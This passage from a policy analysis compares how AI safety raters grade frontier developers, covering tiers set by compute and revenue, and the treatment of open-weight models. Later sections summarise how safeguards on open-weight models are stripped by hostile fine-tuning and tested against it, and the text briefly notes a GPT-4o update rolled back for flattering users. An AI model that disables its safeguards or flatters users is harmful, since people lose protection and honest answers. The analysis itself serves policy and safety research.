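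The regional rule probably explains why Mistral was added. A firm of similar strength in Canada or South Korea wouldn't have benefited from it, because North America and Asia already had stronger candidates. Whether a firm behind the frontier gets a grade therefore depends partly on how strong the other firms in its region are.

Seven outside experts graded the firms using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. They gave letter grades for the areas they knew about, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six areas. For safety frameworks, it used SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence, but the experts decided the grades.

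The institute's grading most resembles the survey of outside researchers that Alaga and colleagues proposed. They also suggested Delphi studies, in which graders can revise their marks after discussing them, and audits with access to confidential information. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't tell whether all the experts failed a company or only some did. SaferAI's scores are much easier to check.

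| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | Grade for frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F (0.65) |
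| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F (0.33) |

Mistral came last, with an F in five areas and a D- in information sharing. The experts faulted it for having no framework or governance structure, for weak results on safety benchmarks, and for leaders who play down the risks of frontier AI. Some of the indicators, such as protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, depend on control over released models that open-weight developers give up.

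Letter grades make some gaps look larger than they are. The institute appears to round down, so xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points. But Mistral and Anthropic are more than two full grades apart regardless of rounding.

### Allowances for Chinese law

The institute's experts grade against absolute standards, which it says keeps expectations the same "regardless of company size or geography". It doesn't lower its standards for small firms or weak models, but it has made an allowance for Chinese firms, and the form of that allowance has changed.

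In the index's Summer 2025 edition, the institute gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades and added a caveat, but didn't adjust the grades for it. It explained that firms scored better for self-governance and information sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It also noted that China already regulated advanced AI, so Chinese firms relied less on voluntary safety policies than firms in countries without such rules.

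By 2026 the institute was giving the experts a short account of the relevant Chinese laws, technical standards and policy guidance for each area before they graded, so that they wouldn't judge Chinese firms by American and European habits of publishing voluntary policies. The experts also received summaries of the EU's Code of Practice and of laws in California, New York and Illinois.

Domestic regulation seems to have helped some firms. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- for safety frameworks although neither has published one, and the institute wrote that their ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership". It wrote the same of DeepSeek, which still got an F for frameworks. Mistral also got an F, although it works under European law and has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

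There is a good case for counting legal requirements towards a company's grade, because mandatory testing before release gives the public some protection whether or not the company has published a policy. But the Seoul commitments are a promise to publish, and a security assessment for a Chinese regulator doesn't fulfil it. The Chinese rules also deal mainly with harms other than catastrophe, as Zhang and colleagues describe. A D- for safety frameworks is generous to Z.ai as a signatory, and xAI, which published a framework, scored only slightly higher.

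Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so their low grades don't mean they broke a promise. The institute does include adherence to those commitments among its ten indicators for information sharing, but the indicators have no fixed weights, so nobody outside the panel can tell how much this one affected the two firms' grades.

### Who has no grade at all

Every firm that SaferAI rated had signed at Seoul. Together with the institute's list, its ratings cover fourteen of the twenty signatories.

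| | Rated by SaferAI | Not rated by SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Graded by the Future of Life Institute | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Mistral, Zhipu |
| Not graded by the Future of Life Institute | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |

Only the frontier five have results from both ratings. The seven firms in the lower left have detailed scores for their documents but no grade for their conduct, so these two ratings don't show whether Naver actually tests its models every three months. Six firms have neither. This may not matter much for Samsung or Inflection, since neither seems to be building frontier models. MiniMax, however, was still releasing stronger models when SaferAI finished its ratings. It avoided a bad grade from all three raters because it signed too late for The Midas Project's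 tracker, had no framework for SaferAI to score and wasn't among the institute's nine companies.

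## Should demands rise with a firm's capability?

Most people who work on safety frameworks accept some form of proportionality, the principle that a firm should have to do more as its models become more dangerous. They disagree about where to apply it. It can go in a firm's framework, as promises that take effect only when a model reaches a threshold, or in the grader's rubric, as fewer or lighter criteria for less capable firms. SaferAI's ratings allowed for it in the frameworks but not in the rubric.

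### One rule, two firms

Alder, a hypothetical leading laboratory, has 4,000 staff. Birch, a hypothetical start-up, has 40, and its models are about a year behind Alder's. Both have published the same rule. Each will run a trial in which people with basic biology training attempt a hazardous laboratory procedure, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. If those using the model complete at least twice as many steps as the others, the firm will hold back the model until outside testers have tried and failed to get past its safeguards.

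| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Twice the internet-only result | Twice the internet-only result |
| Trial result | 2.6 times | 1.2 times |
| What the firm owes now | Hold the release, strengthen the safeguards, bring in outside testers | Publish the result, repeat the trial on the next model |
| Mark for having a clear threshold | Full | Full |

Both firms face the same question, but they have to act differently. If Birch's next model scores 2.3, Birch's heavier duties begin that day without anyone reclassifying it. If a grader had dropped the biology criteria for Birch because it was small, Birch would have had little reason to write the rule, and the grader would have had to notice the stronger model and move Birch up a tier.

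Stelling and colleagues describe such a rule as a pair of measurements. A key risk indicator measures the danger, here the ratio of completed steps, and a key control indicator measures the safeguards, here whether testers can get past them. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own, and a firm that can't meet this requirement should pause.

Excerpts collected by METR show that several frameworks require more as a model's capability rises. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches its High level, and during development for one that reaches Critical. Microsoft rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical, and a model that offers only publicly available information about weapons counts as low. A weak model can therefore be rated on the same scale as a strong one while triggering almost no requirements.

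The method helps only firms that have thresholds. METR found them in nine of the twelve published frameworks, but not in those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. None of the three led the field in capability, so some of the firms with the most to gain from an if-then rule hadn't written one. METR also found no conditions for halting development or deployment in Cohere's framework.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal for firms behind the frontier. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so a follower using the same rule would cross the threshold even if rivals had released equally capable models a year earlier. Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a follower could argue that its model adds nothing to what is already on the market, however dangerous the market became. Stelling and colleagues warn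 that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

### The case for lighter criteria

Much of what a thorough rubric rewards takes about the same amount of work at a company of any size. Illinois's new AI law, for example, requires a framework on ten topics, a yearly review of it, regular summaries of the risks from internal use and a yearly independent audit. If this work occupied four people, they would make up 0.1% of Alder's staff and 10% of Birch's, and Birch's four would probably otherwise be testing its models.

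Irrelevant paperwork can also make readers less careful. A phone maker that has to explain how it would contain a model that resists its developers will most likely copy a paragraph from someone else's framework. People who read a dozen such documents learn to skim them, and may then skim an important one.

The supply-chain argument concerns which firms are able to act. The firm that trains a model can test it before anyone else has it, change its behaviour and guard its weights. A firm that builds a customer-service tool on another company's model can do none of this, but it knows its customers and can restrict what they do. New York's RAISE Act follows this logic. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models fall outside the Act's definition of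 a frontier developer.

The Seoul signatories have all trained models of their own, so this argument applies only to parts of their business, such as the Samsung phones that run Google's Gemini.

California's legislators accepted much of the case for lighter demands. In the findings that open the state's frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they called for tracking the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

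### The case for the same criteria

The Seoul text sets the same terms for every signatory, and a firm that wanted lighter terms could have asked for them or declined to sign. A grader who adds tiers afterwards is judging firms against commitments they did not make.

The safety objection is that danger depends much more on what a model can do than on its rank. Someone planning an attack needs only a model that is good enough. If the leading models cross a dangerous line this year, a follower that is a year behind will cross it next year, when a rubric based on rank would still be treating it leniently. The best open models lag by an estimated three months to a year, as noted earlier, so a rubric revised annually could always be late. Another finding by California's legislators is that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future,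 and that the state may then need more legislation. New York's legislators borrowed many of California's findings for their own law but left out both of these.

Tiers also bring back the problem that if firms classify themselves, they can avoid stricter demands by choosing a lower tier. A fixed training threshold still gives developers a reason to stop just short of it if they owe nothing below it.

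The strength of each case depends on the criterion. The cost argument has little force against asking a firm to write down a threshold and what it would do on reaching it, because a small team can do this in days or weeks, and the plan is useful because the model doesn't exist yet. The argument has much more force against criteria about proof, such as independent audits, large trials with human participants and round-the-clock monitoring, which are expensive and reveal little to the public about a model that is nowhere near dangerous. So graders have good reason to ask every signatory for the same kind of plan and to expect more evidence as a firm's models approach its thresholds. Alaga and colleagues' idea of judging effort against the stakes would allow this without removing any criteria.

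### Four possible dividing lines

Anyone who wants tiers has to decide what separates them. California's law offers useful criteria. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, considering whether developers can tell before training whether a definition covers them, how simple it is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

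| Dividing line | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, roughly | Only if the firm publishes enough detail | Efficient models and copies of stronger ones |
| Measured capability | No | Yes, if they can use the model | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| Revenue | Yes | Yes for listed companies, often not for private ones | Well-funded firms with few sales |
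| Role as developer or deployer | Yes | Usually | How strong the developer's model is |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform to train a model. Legislators like it because a developer plans it in advance and can count it. A common approximation for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of parameters in use for each token (a word or part of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same figure that Meta published.

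But compute is a poor guide to danger. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) names efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning as undermining compute thresholds. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's answers, giving it much of the stronger model's ability with far less computation. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, can add a lot of ability after the main training run.

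Measured capability is closest to what matters, and an if-then framework is already built on capability thresholds set by the firm. But nobody can measure a model that doesn't exist yet, and weak testing makes a model look safer than it is. Revenue indicates whether a firm can afford the work, though it understates the resources of start-ups funded by investors. Mistral's 2024 sales were a small fraction of the €600 million it raised that June.

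### Where the laws draw their lines

Four laws now set tiers for AI developers, three of them American state laws. Illinois became the third state to pass one when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it was the first to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| Law | Lower tier and its duties | Upper tier and its added duties | Start |
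|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All providers of general-purpose models: technical documents, a copyright policy, a summary of training content | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations: evaluations, adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of a model above 10²⁶ operations: a basic report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | Revenue above $500 million as well: a published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | January 2026 |
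| New York RAISE Act | Same line and basic report, incident reports within 72 hours | Same revenue line and framework, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the state's costs | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same line and basic report, incident reports within 72 hours | Same revenue line and framework, plus a disclosure statement, a share of the costs and a yearly independent audit | Statement from January 2027, framework and audit from January 2028 |

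#### The European Union

The EU bases its upper tier on capability and uses compute as a proxy. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page puts a model in the tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Its criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces from an annex to the Act, include the model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results and number of business users.

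The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the tier as covering the most advanced models "at that point in time", or those with an equivalent impact. This is close to the Seoul footnote's definition of a frontier model, but the Act adds a compute threshold and a regulator who can overrule the firm. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can still contest the classification by arguing to the regulator that its model is harmless, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that it must base its case on the model's capabilities.

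Firms that adapt someone else's model mostly stay out of both tiers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating a firm as a provider if its changes used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For models in the upper tier, the EU's Code of Practice requires a firm to define at least one tier of risk that its model has not yet reached, according to METR's extract, so the firm has to plan beyond its current model. Article 56 of the Act requires a code's reporting commitments to reflect differences in firms' size and capacity. The introduction to the Code's safety chapter allows simpler compliance for small and mid-sized companies, such as exemption from some reports, but they must still write a framework. This is close to the approach recommended above, in which a small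 firm has the same planning duty but less to prove.

#### California, New York and Illinois

The three states take the opposite approach. All of them count a firm as a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only a "large" frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, has to write and publish a safety framework. Affiliates' revenue counts toward that threshold, so a small laboratory inside a large group counts as large.

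A frontier developer below the revenue line has to publish little more than a product description, with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers, so a small firm with an extremely capable model would face no fine under those clauses for ignoring its duties. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York and Illinois.

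As first passed in June 2025, New York's RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It would therefore have covered a start-up with rich investors and no sales. It also covered models that a firm distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. The final version adopted California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and dropped the distillation clause. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), instead contains the revenue threshold and an exemption for universities' academic research.

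The state laws handle the baseline better than some companies do. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", and New York and Illinois use the same words. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same dangerous answer.

### Eight signatories sorted by each line

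Few firms publish their training compute, so several entries below are estimates and some are unknown. The compute and capability columns describe the model named in each row. "Close to the leaders" means close to the best models at the time of release. Revenue figures are for 2025.

| Signatory and model | Above 10²⁵ (EU) | Above 10²⁶ (states) | Close to the leaders | Revenue above $500 million | Role |
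|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, recent models | Yes | Very probably | Yes | Yes | Developer |
| Anthropic, recent models | Yes | Very probably | Yes | Yes | Developer |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Developer |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 2 | Probably | Probably not | A few points behind | Probably not | Developer |
| Zhipu, GLM-4.5 | Probably not | Almost certainly not | Yes, by its own tests | No | Developer |
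| Naver, HyperCLOVA X | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not | Yes | Developer |
| IBM, Granite 3.0 8B | No | No | No | Yes | Developer, also hosts others' models |
| Samsung, Gauss2 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Developer, also deploys Google's Gemini |

The role column barely separates them, since all eight train models.

Grading by revenue and grading by capability give the most different results for Samsung and IBM. Samsung's annual revenue is more than $200 billion, so a threshold based on revenue alone would put it in the same tier as Google. The state laws avoid this by requiring a firm to meet both the compute threshold and the revenue threshold. IBM trained Granite 3.0 8B on about 12 trillion tokens, which by the formula is roughly 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the states' compute threshold. Based on that model, IBM would have no duties under any of the three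 state laws, though it could afford to meet them all. The same is probably true of Samsung, but it hasn't published the figures needed to confirm this.

Zhipu is the opposite case. When it released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, it ranked the model third overall among those it compared on twelve benchmarks. GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token, and Zhipu trained it on about 22 trillion tokens, so the formula gives roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a much weaker model from 2023. The GLM-4.5 figure leaves out reinforcement learning, which would have had to take more computation than the main training run to bring the total to 10²⁵. Zhipu's 2024 revenue was also small, about 312 million yuan (some $43 million). The two compute lines and the revenue line would therefore probably all put this strong model in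 a light tier or in none. Only its measured capability and Zhipu's role as a developer would put it alongside OpenAI's models.

The two compute thresholds can also give different results for the same model. Meta's Llama 3.1 was above the EU's threshold but below the states', so it would belong in the upper tier under the EU's rules and in no tier under California's.

For a grader, the legal thresholds are more useful as extra information than as a reason to drop criteria. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will require large frontier developers to file disclosure statements, and state agencies will have to publish lists of the firms that have filed. A grader can then use the lists to see which of the twenty Seoul signatories accept that they are large frontier developers. A firm's absence will be harder to interpret, because the firm may be below a threshold, may not operate in the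 state or may not have filed.

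## Can one checklist grade open-weight and closed developers?

None of the dividing lines in the previous section accounts for whether a firm publishes its models' weights. Meta and Google would share a tier by compute, revenue or capability, yet in 2024 anyone could download Meta's best language model, while Google kept Gemini's weights private. Many rubric criteria assume that a firm can recall its model, but once the weights are published, people can alter the model and pass on copies that the firm can't recall.

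### Which criteria depend on who holds the weights?

| Effect of publishing the weights | Typical criteria | What the firm can still do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Identifying risks, setting thresholds, testing before release, deciding who approves a release, protecting whistleblowers | Everything a closed developer can do |
| The firm loses control | Watching how people use the model, banning accounts, filtering prompts and answers, withdrawing the model | All of it on the firm's own service, none of it on downloaded copies |
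| The criterion changes meaning | Weight security, refusal tests, watermarks, rewards for reporting flaws | Some of it, mostly before release |

A firm can assess the risk of biological weapons, set a threshold and give someone the power to block a release, whether or not it plans to publish the weights. If anything, testing before release matters more for an open-weight developer, because it cannot withdraw the weights once they are public.

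Some criteria require control over a model after its release, and closed developers have exercised that control. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it said was a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign that used its Claude Code tool against about thirty targets. It banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. Nobody could have enforced such an order against downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

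But closed developers' control is far from complete. The institute also describes a 2026 mass shooting in Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier but failed to detect a second account the attacker opened. A rubric that gives full marks for having a monitoring system, regardless of how often it works, makes hosting look safer than it is.

The Seoul list of good practices covers security only for "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so an open-weight developer should protect its weights as well as any other developer until it publishes them. A thief who takes the weights a month before the planned release gets a model that the firm hasn't finished testing and might have decided not to release.

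For a firm that has published its weights, the sensible security mark is for how well it protected them before it decided to release them. A zero would penalise the firm for failing to guard something it gave away on purpose. Giving it full marks because it has nothing left to protect would be worse, since publishing everything would then be the easiest way to earn full marks for security.

Refusal scores also mean different things for open-weight and closed models. The institute reports results from AIR-Bench 2024, a set of 5,694 tests that measures how often a model appropriately refuses requests. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) publishes its frontier weights, and its GLM 5.1 scored 0.94, just above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.93 and well above Mistral Large at 0.40. The score is a fair guide to how a model will respond to users if they can reach it only through its developer's service, but for a downloadable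 model it covers only unaltered copies. Z.ai deserves credit for its result, since most users never alter the model, but the result is little evidence of what a determined attacker could do with it.

### What SaferAI's marks show

Stelling and colleagues graded open-weight and closed developers with the same scoring rules and 65 criteria. They did not excuse open-weight developers from any criterion or deduct marks for publishing weights. The clearest comparison is between Anthropic and OpenAI, which kept their strongest models closed, and Meta and Nvidia, which had published the weights of important models.

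| SaferAI criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment, meaning security against theft of the model | 40% | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| Deployment measures, meaning safeguards against misuse | 40% | 40% | 25% | 19% |
| Monitoring, overall | 51% | 39% | 26% | 9% |
| *of which* testing for dangerous capabilities | 64% | 36% | 20% | 2% |
| *of which* checking that safeguards still work | 43% | 43% | 20% | 10% |
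| *of which* looking for new risks after release | 5% | 10% | 75% | 5% |

The two open-weight developers did worse on nearly every row, but openness explains less of this than it seems to. SaferAI's "monitoring" mostly means repeating tests on the model and its safeguards rather than watching users, so a firm can do much of it without hosting the model. Nvidia, for instance, scored 2% for capability testing because of a missing test schedule and other gaps that it could have filled while still publishing weights.

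On containment, Nvidia got 50% for how precisely it described its security measures, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI. It fell behind them because it offered no proof that the measures were sufficient and no outside check. Meta got only 10% for describing its measures, but 75% for stating how secure a model must be at each level of risk. At its critical level, for example, only a small number of experts may have access. OpenAI got 10% for its security goals, so an open-weight developer had set clearer goals than a leading closed one.

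Meta also had the best mark of all twelve firms for finding new risks after release. It holds periodic threat-modelling exercises and workshops with experts, and says it may add new kinds of risk to its assessments. These practices don't require access to users' conversations.

The deployment criteria fit open-weight developers worst. Stelling and colleagues list output filters and usage monitoring as examples of deployment measures, and both require a hosted service. They gave their highest mark for deployment targets, 75%, to OpenAI, which named three targets: its models should resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, its staff should detect harmful use, and only vetted users should get access to sensitive abilities. No firm can meet the last two for a model that anyone can download, including the open models OpenAI published in August 2025.

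Meta's low mark of 10% for its own deployment targets had another cause. The company promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate". The researchers also note that Meta commits to stress-testing its safeguards only for "models that are not being considered for external release". This seems backwards for an open-weight developer, because outsiders can dismantle the safeguards on the models it releases.

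Containment, deployment measures and checks on safeguards together make up just under 14% of SaferAI's score. Matching Anthropic on all three would have raised Meta's total by about three points, from 21% to 24%, still ten points behind Anthropic. It would have raised Nvidia's by about the same amount, from 16% to 19%. Dropping the three criteria would leave Meta's total at about 21% and lower Nvidia's by about half a point, because Nvidia's average on them is slightly better than on the rest. Openness therefore can't be the main reason why either firm trails Anthropic.

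### The Future of Life Institute counted openness both ways

The Future of Life Institute asks about open weights directly. One of its nine indicators for current harms is whether a firm prevents users from disabling safeguards through fine-tuning, which is extra training on a smaller set of examples. The institute distinguishes fine-tuning on the firm's own platform, where safety filters stay on, from a full release of the weights, which lets users disable every protection unless the firm has built in safeguards that resist tampering.

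According to the evidence sheets the institute gave its experts, Mistral and Z.ai have fully released frontier models without tamper-resistant safeguards. The institute lists the weights of Meta's frontier model, Muse Spark, as protected, but notes that Meta had earlier published the Llama family without tamper-resistant safeguards. If a firm discloses nothing about its policy on weights or fine-tuning, the institute treats both as closed to the public. This rule favours firms that don't disclose their policies, which is odd for an index that otherwise rewards disclosure.

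Another indicator in the same group, on user privacy, favors open-weight developers. The institute accepts the availability of weights for private hosting as evidence that a firm respects privacy, because a hospital or law firm can then run the model without sending its data to anyone. Releasing weights therefore counts against Mistral and Z.ai on safeguards but in their favor on privacy.

Because the indicators have no fixed weights, outsiders can't tell which effect was larger. The grades for current harms suggest that neither had much influence. Z.ai got a C- although it publishes its frontier model, while Meta got a D- although it had stopped doing so, and Mistral got an F. In its summary of these grades, the institute cites Meta's record on children's safety and Mistral's poor benchmark results but doesn't mention published model weights.

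The institute does not grade how well firms guard their model weights, because firms rarely disclose what they spend on it. Poor security therefore does not lower a closed developer's grade in this index, while the experts grading Mistral see a note that its weights are public, even though the same people could end up with both firms' models.

### The objection that the checklist describes a hosted service

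An open-weight developer can fairly complain that rubric writers had a company like OpenAI in mind. Rubric writers ask about accounts, filters and logs because firms that sell access to their models use those tools. They give little credit for the benefits of releasing a model's weights, above all that outsiders can inspect the model.

SaferAI's own results support this complaint. All twelve firms scored zero on its criterion for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. A researcher who has downloaded a model needs no such promise, because the developer can't cut off access or hold back the report. Another criterion is whether third parties can repeat the firm's capability tests. Anthropic got 50% and Meta 10%, although any well-equipped laboratory could run tests on Llama and far fewer could do the same on Claude. The marks are correct by SaferAI's rules,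 since it scores promises in frameworks, but they leave out the independent testing that open weights make possible.

Closed developers often attach conditions to outside testing. The institute reports that Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new general method of bypassing its safeguards and requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI offered $25,000 in a similar programme for GPT-5.5, also under a non-disclosure agreement. Mistral and Z.ai have no public programme of this kind and so get no credit for one, but nobody has to sign anything before attacking their models and publishing the results.

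According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), closed developers frequently adopt techniques and risk-reduction practices that began with open-weight models. A rubric that grades each firm separately cannot account for these benefits to other firms.

However, inspection mostly happens after release, when a closed developer could fix a flaw for every user but an open-weight developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Inspection can also help attackers, including those targeting another firm's models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious users may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models that would be harder to find by using the closed models alone.

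### The objection that release is a choice

Others argue that an open-weight developer shouldn't be marked "not applicable" on withdrawing a model, because it chose to publish the weights and give up that ability. Palantir's flagship products, by contrast, generated nothing to watermark. Marking both "not applicable" would treat a deliberate loss of control the same as not having a relevant product.

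This is a strong argument against excusing open-weight developers, but a weaker one for failing them on every affected criterion. A rubric with separate lines for monitoring, bans, filters and withdrawal would penalize a firm four times for one decision, and by the same amount whether the model was harmless or dangerous. IBM would lose as many marks for releasing a small Granite model as a firm that released a model able to help build a weapon.

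The two sides disagree mainly about how much harm a model could do without its safeguards. If it could do very little, the absence of monitoring and bans hardly matters. If it could give serious help with a weapon, outside inspection doesn't make up for the loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that open-weight models bring benefits as well as risks, but says that some models might enable acute misuse if a developer published their weights, even with safeguards in place.

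### How long do built-in safeguards last?

An open-weight developer can still build protection into the model itself, usually by training it to refuse dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that such safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. An attacker can undo the refusal training, delete the code that blocks harmful uses or fine-tune the model to get better at a harmful task. Many users lack the skill or motive to do this, so the concern is a determined minority.

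People have fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to switch off safeguards, according to analyses cited in the 2025 update to the report. The update calls the techniques for reducing such risks immature.

Researchers have tried to make the protection harder to remove. One approach, called unlearning, tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model. The Singapore document reports that the best tamper-resistant versions withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning by outside testers. In each step, the attacker uses a small batch of text to adjust the weights slightly, so several hundred steps take little time.

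Filtering does better because the developer removes dangerous material from the training data before the model learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with text on biological hazards. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Filtering also worked well combined with some of those methods.

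The researchers themselves ask whether 10,000 steps is enough. Those steps use little text by a developer's standards, since Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about fifty thousand times as much. But the team argues that the real obstacle may be getting good data for hostile fine-tuning, because collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. That would stop most amateurs but probably not a government.

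Filtering has other limits. A filtered model can still read a hazardous document that its user supplies, and removing texts about pathogens is easier than removing knowledge of hacking, which overlaps with ordinary programming. The result is good evidence that an open-weight developer can reduce biological risk before release, but it doesn't show that the developer can match the control of a hosted service. It also gives closed developers a reason to filter, in case someone steals their weights.

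A grader has reason to stop accepting "we train our models to refuse" as a full answer from a firm that publishes weights. A firm that filters its training data and reports how many steps of tampering the model withstood deserves more credit than one that only trains for refusals.

### IBM's 95 and IBM's F

An open-weight developer can rank first on a checklist that covers a different subject. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers began in 2023, grades what firms disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition, the highest mark of any firm, but almost certainly got an F in the Seoul tracker.

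IBM's transparency index result and its F are both reasonable, because IBM discloses a great deal about its Granite models but has published no framework for severe risks. The index result is not evidence that IBM would handle a dangerous model well, nor is the F evidence that it is secretive.

Publishing weights does not by itself explain IBM's high score, because Mistral also publishes weights and finished near the bottom of the same index. Closed developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI scored in between. Anyone who downloads a model gets its parameters, but not a list of its training data, the amount of computation the developer used or the test results. The developer has to disclose those separately, and a closed developer can do so just as easily. Documentation criteria should therefore apply equally to all developers.

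### Grading the release rather than the firm

The labels "open" and "closed" also don't fit many firms, because they publish the weights of some models but not others. Since writing its framework in February 2025, Meta has published the weights of Llama 4 but not those of Muse Spark. The Future of Life Institute lists published weights for eight of the nine companies it covers, all except Anthropic. Of these eight, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba had published some models but kept their frontier ones closed. Only DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had published their frontier models in full.

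OpenAI also has open models, so a separate rubric for open-weight developers would have to cover OpenAI or ignore those models. It makes more sense to apply one rubric to every firm and choose the tests for each major release according to whether its weights are public. Meta would then get a single grade, based on one set of tests for Llama 4, which is open-weight, and another for Muse Spark, which is not.

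### Equivalent tests

Graders can test both kinds of developer equivalently by asking them the same question and accepting different evidence. For misuse, the question is how much harm a realistic attacker could do with the model in the form they would have it. An attacker using a closed model has to get past filters and account checks, while one using an open-weight model may have removed every safeguard that can be removed.

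The Singapore document draws the consequence for testing. A worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. A grader could require the following procedure before a firm publishes weights:

1. The firm describes the attacker it has in mind, including budget, skill and access to data.
2. A testing team removes the model's refusals and fine-tunes it on the dangerous subject within that budget.
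3. The team runs the same capability trial on the altered model as on the original, with any tools an attacker could add.
4. The firm compares the worse of the two results with its threshold, leaving a margin for better techniques later.
5. If the result is over the line, the firm doesn't publish the weights.

Birch, the hypothetical start-up from the previous section, has a threshold of twice the result that people get with the internet alone. Suppose its next model scores 1.2 times that result as shipped and 2.1 times after hostile fine-tuning. An ordinary test would allow any kind of release. The equivalent test rules out publishing the weights, but Birch could still offer the model through its own service if outside testers tried and failed to get past the safeguards there. The threshold is the same as for a closed developer.

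Firms already have most of what they need for this test. The institute found that the leading companies test "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual refusals. Before publishing its open models, OpenAI also fine-tuned the larger one for biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and judged that even this version stayed below its High level. One of SaferAI's criteria mentions testing a fine-tuned or helpful-only model in case attackers obtain the weights. OpenAI scored 90% on it, Anthropic 75%, Meta 50% and Nvidia zero. Meta and Nvidia had the most to learn from the test but had promised the least, so applying this criterion strictly would not favour open-weight developers.

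Other criteria have equivalents too, though some are weaker than the original.

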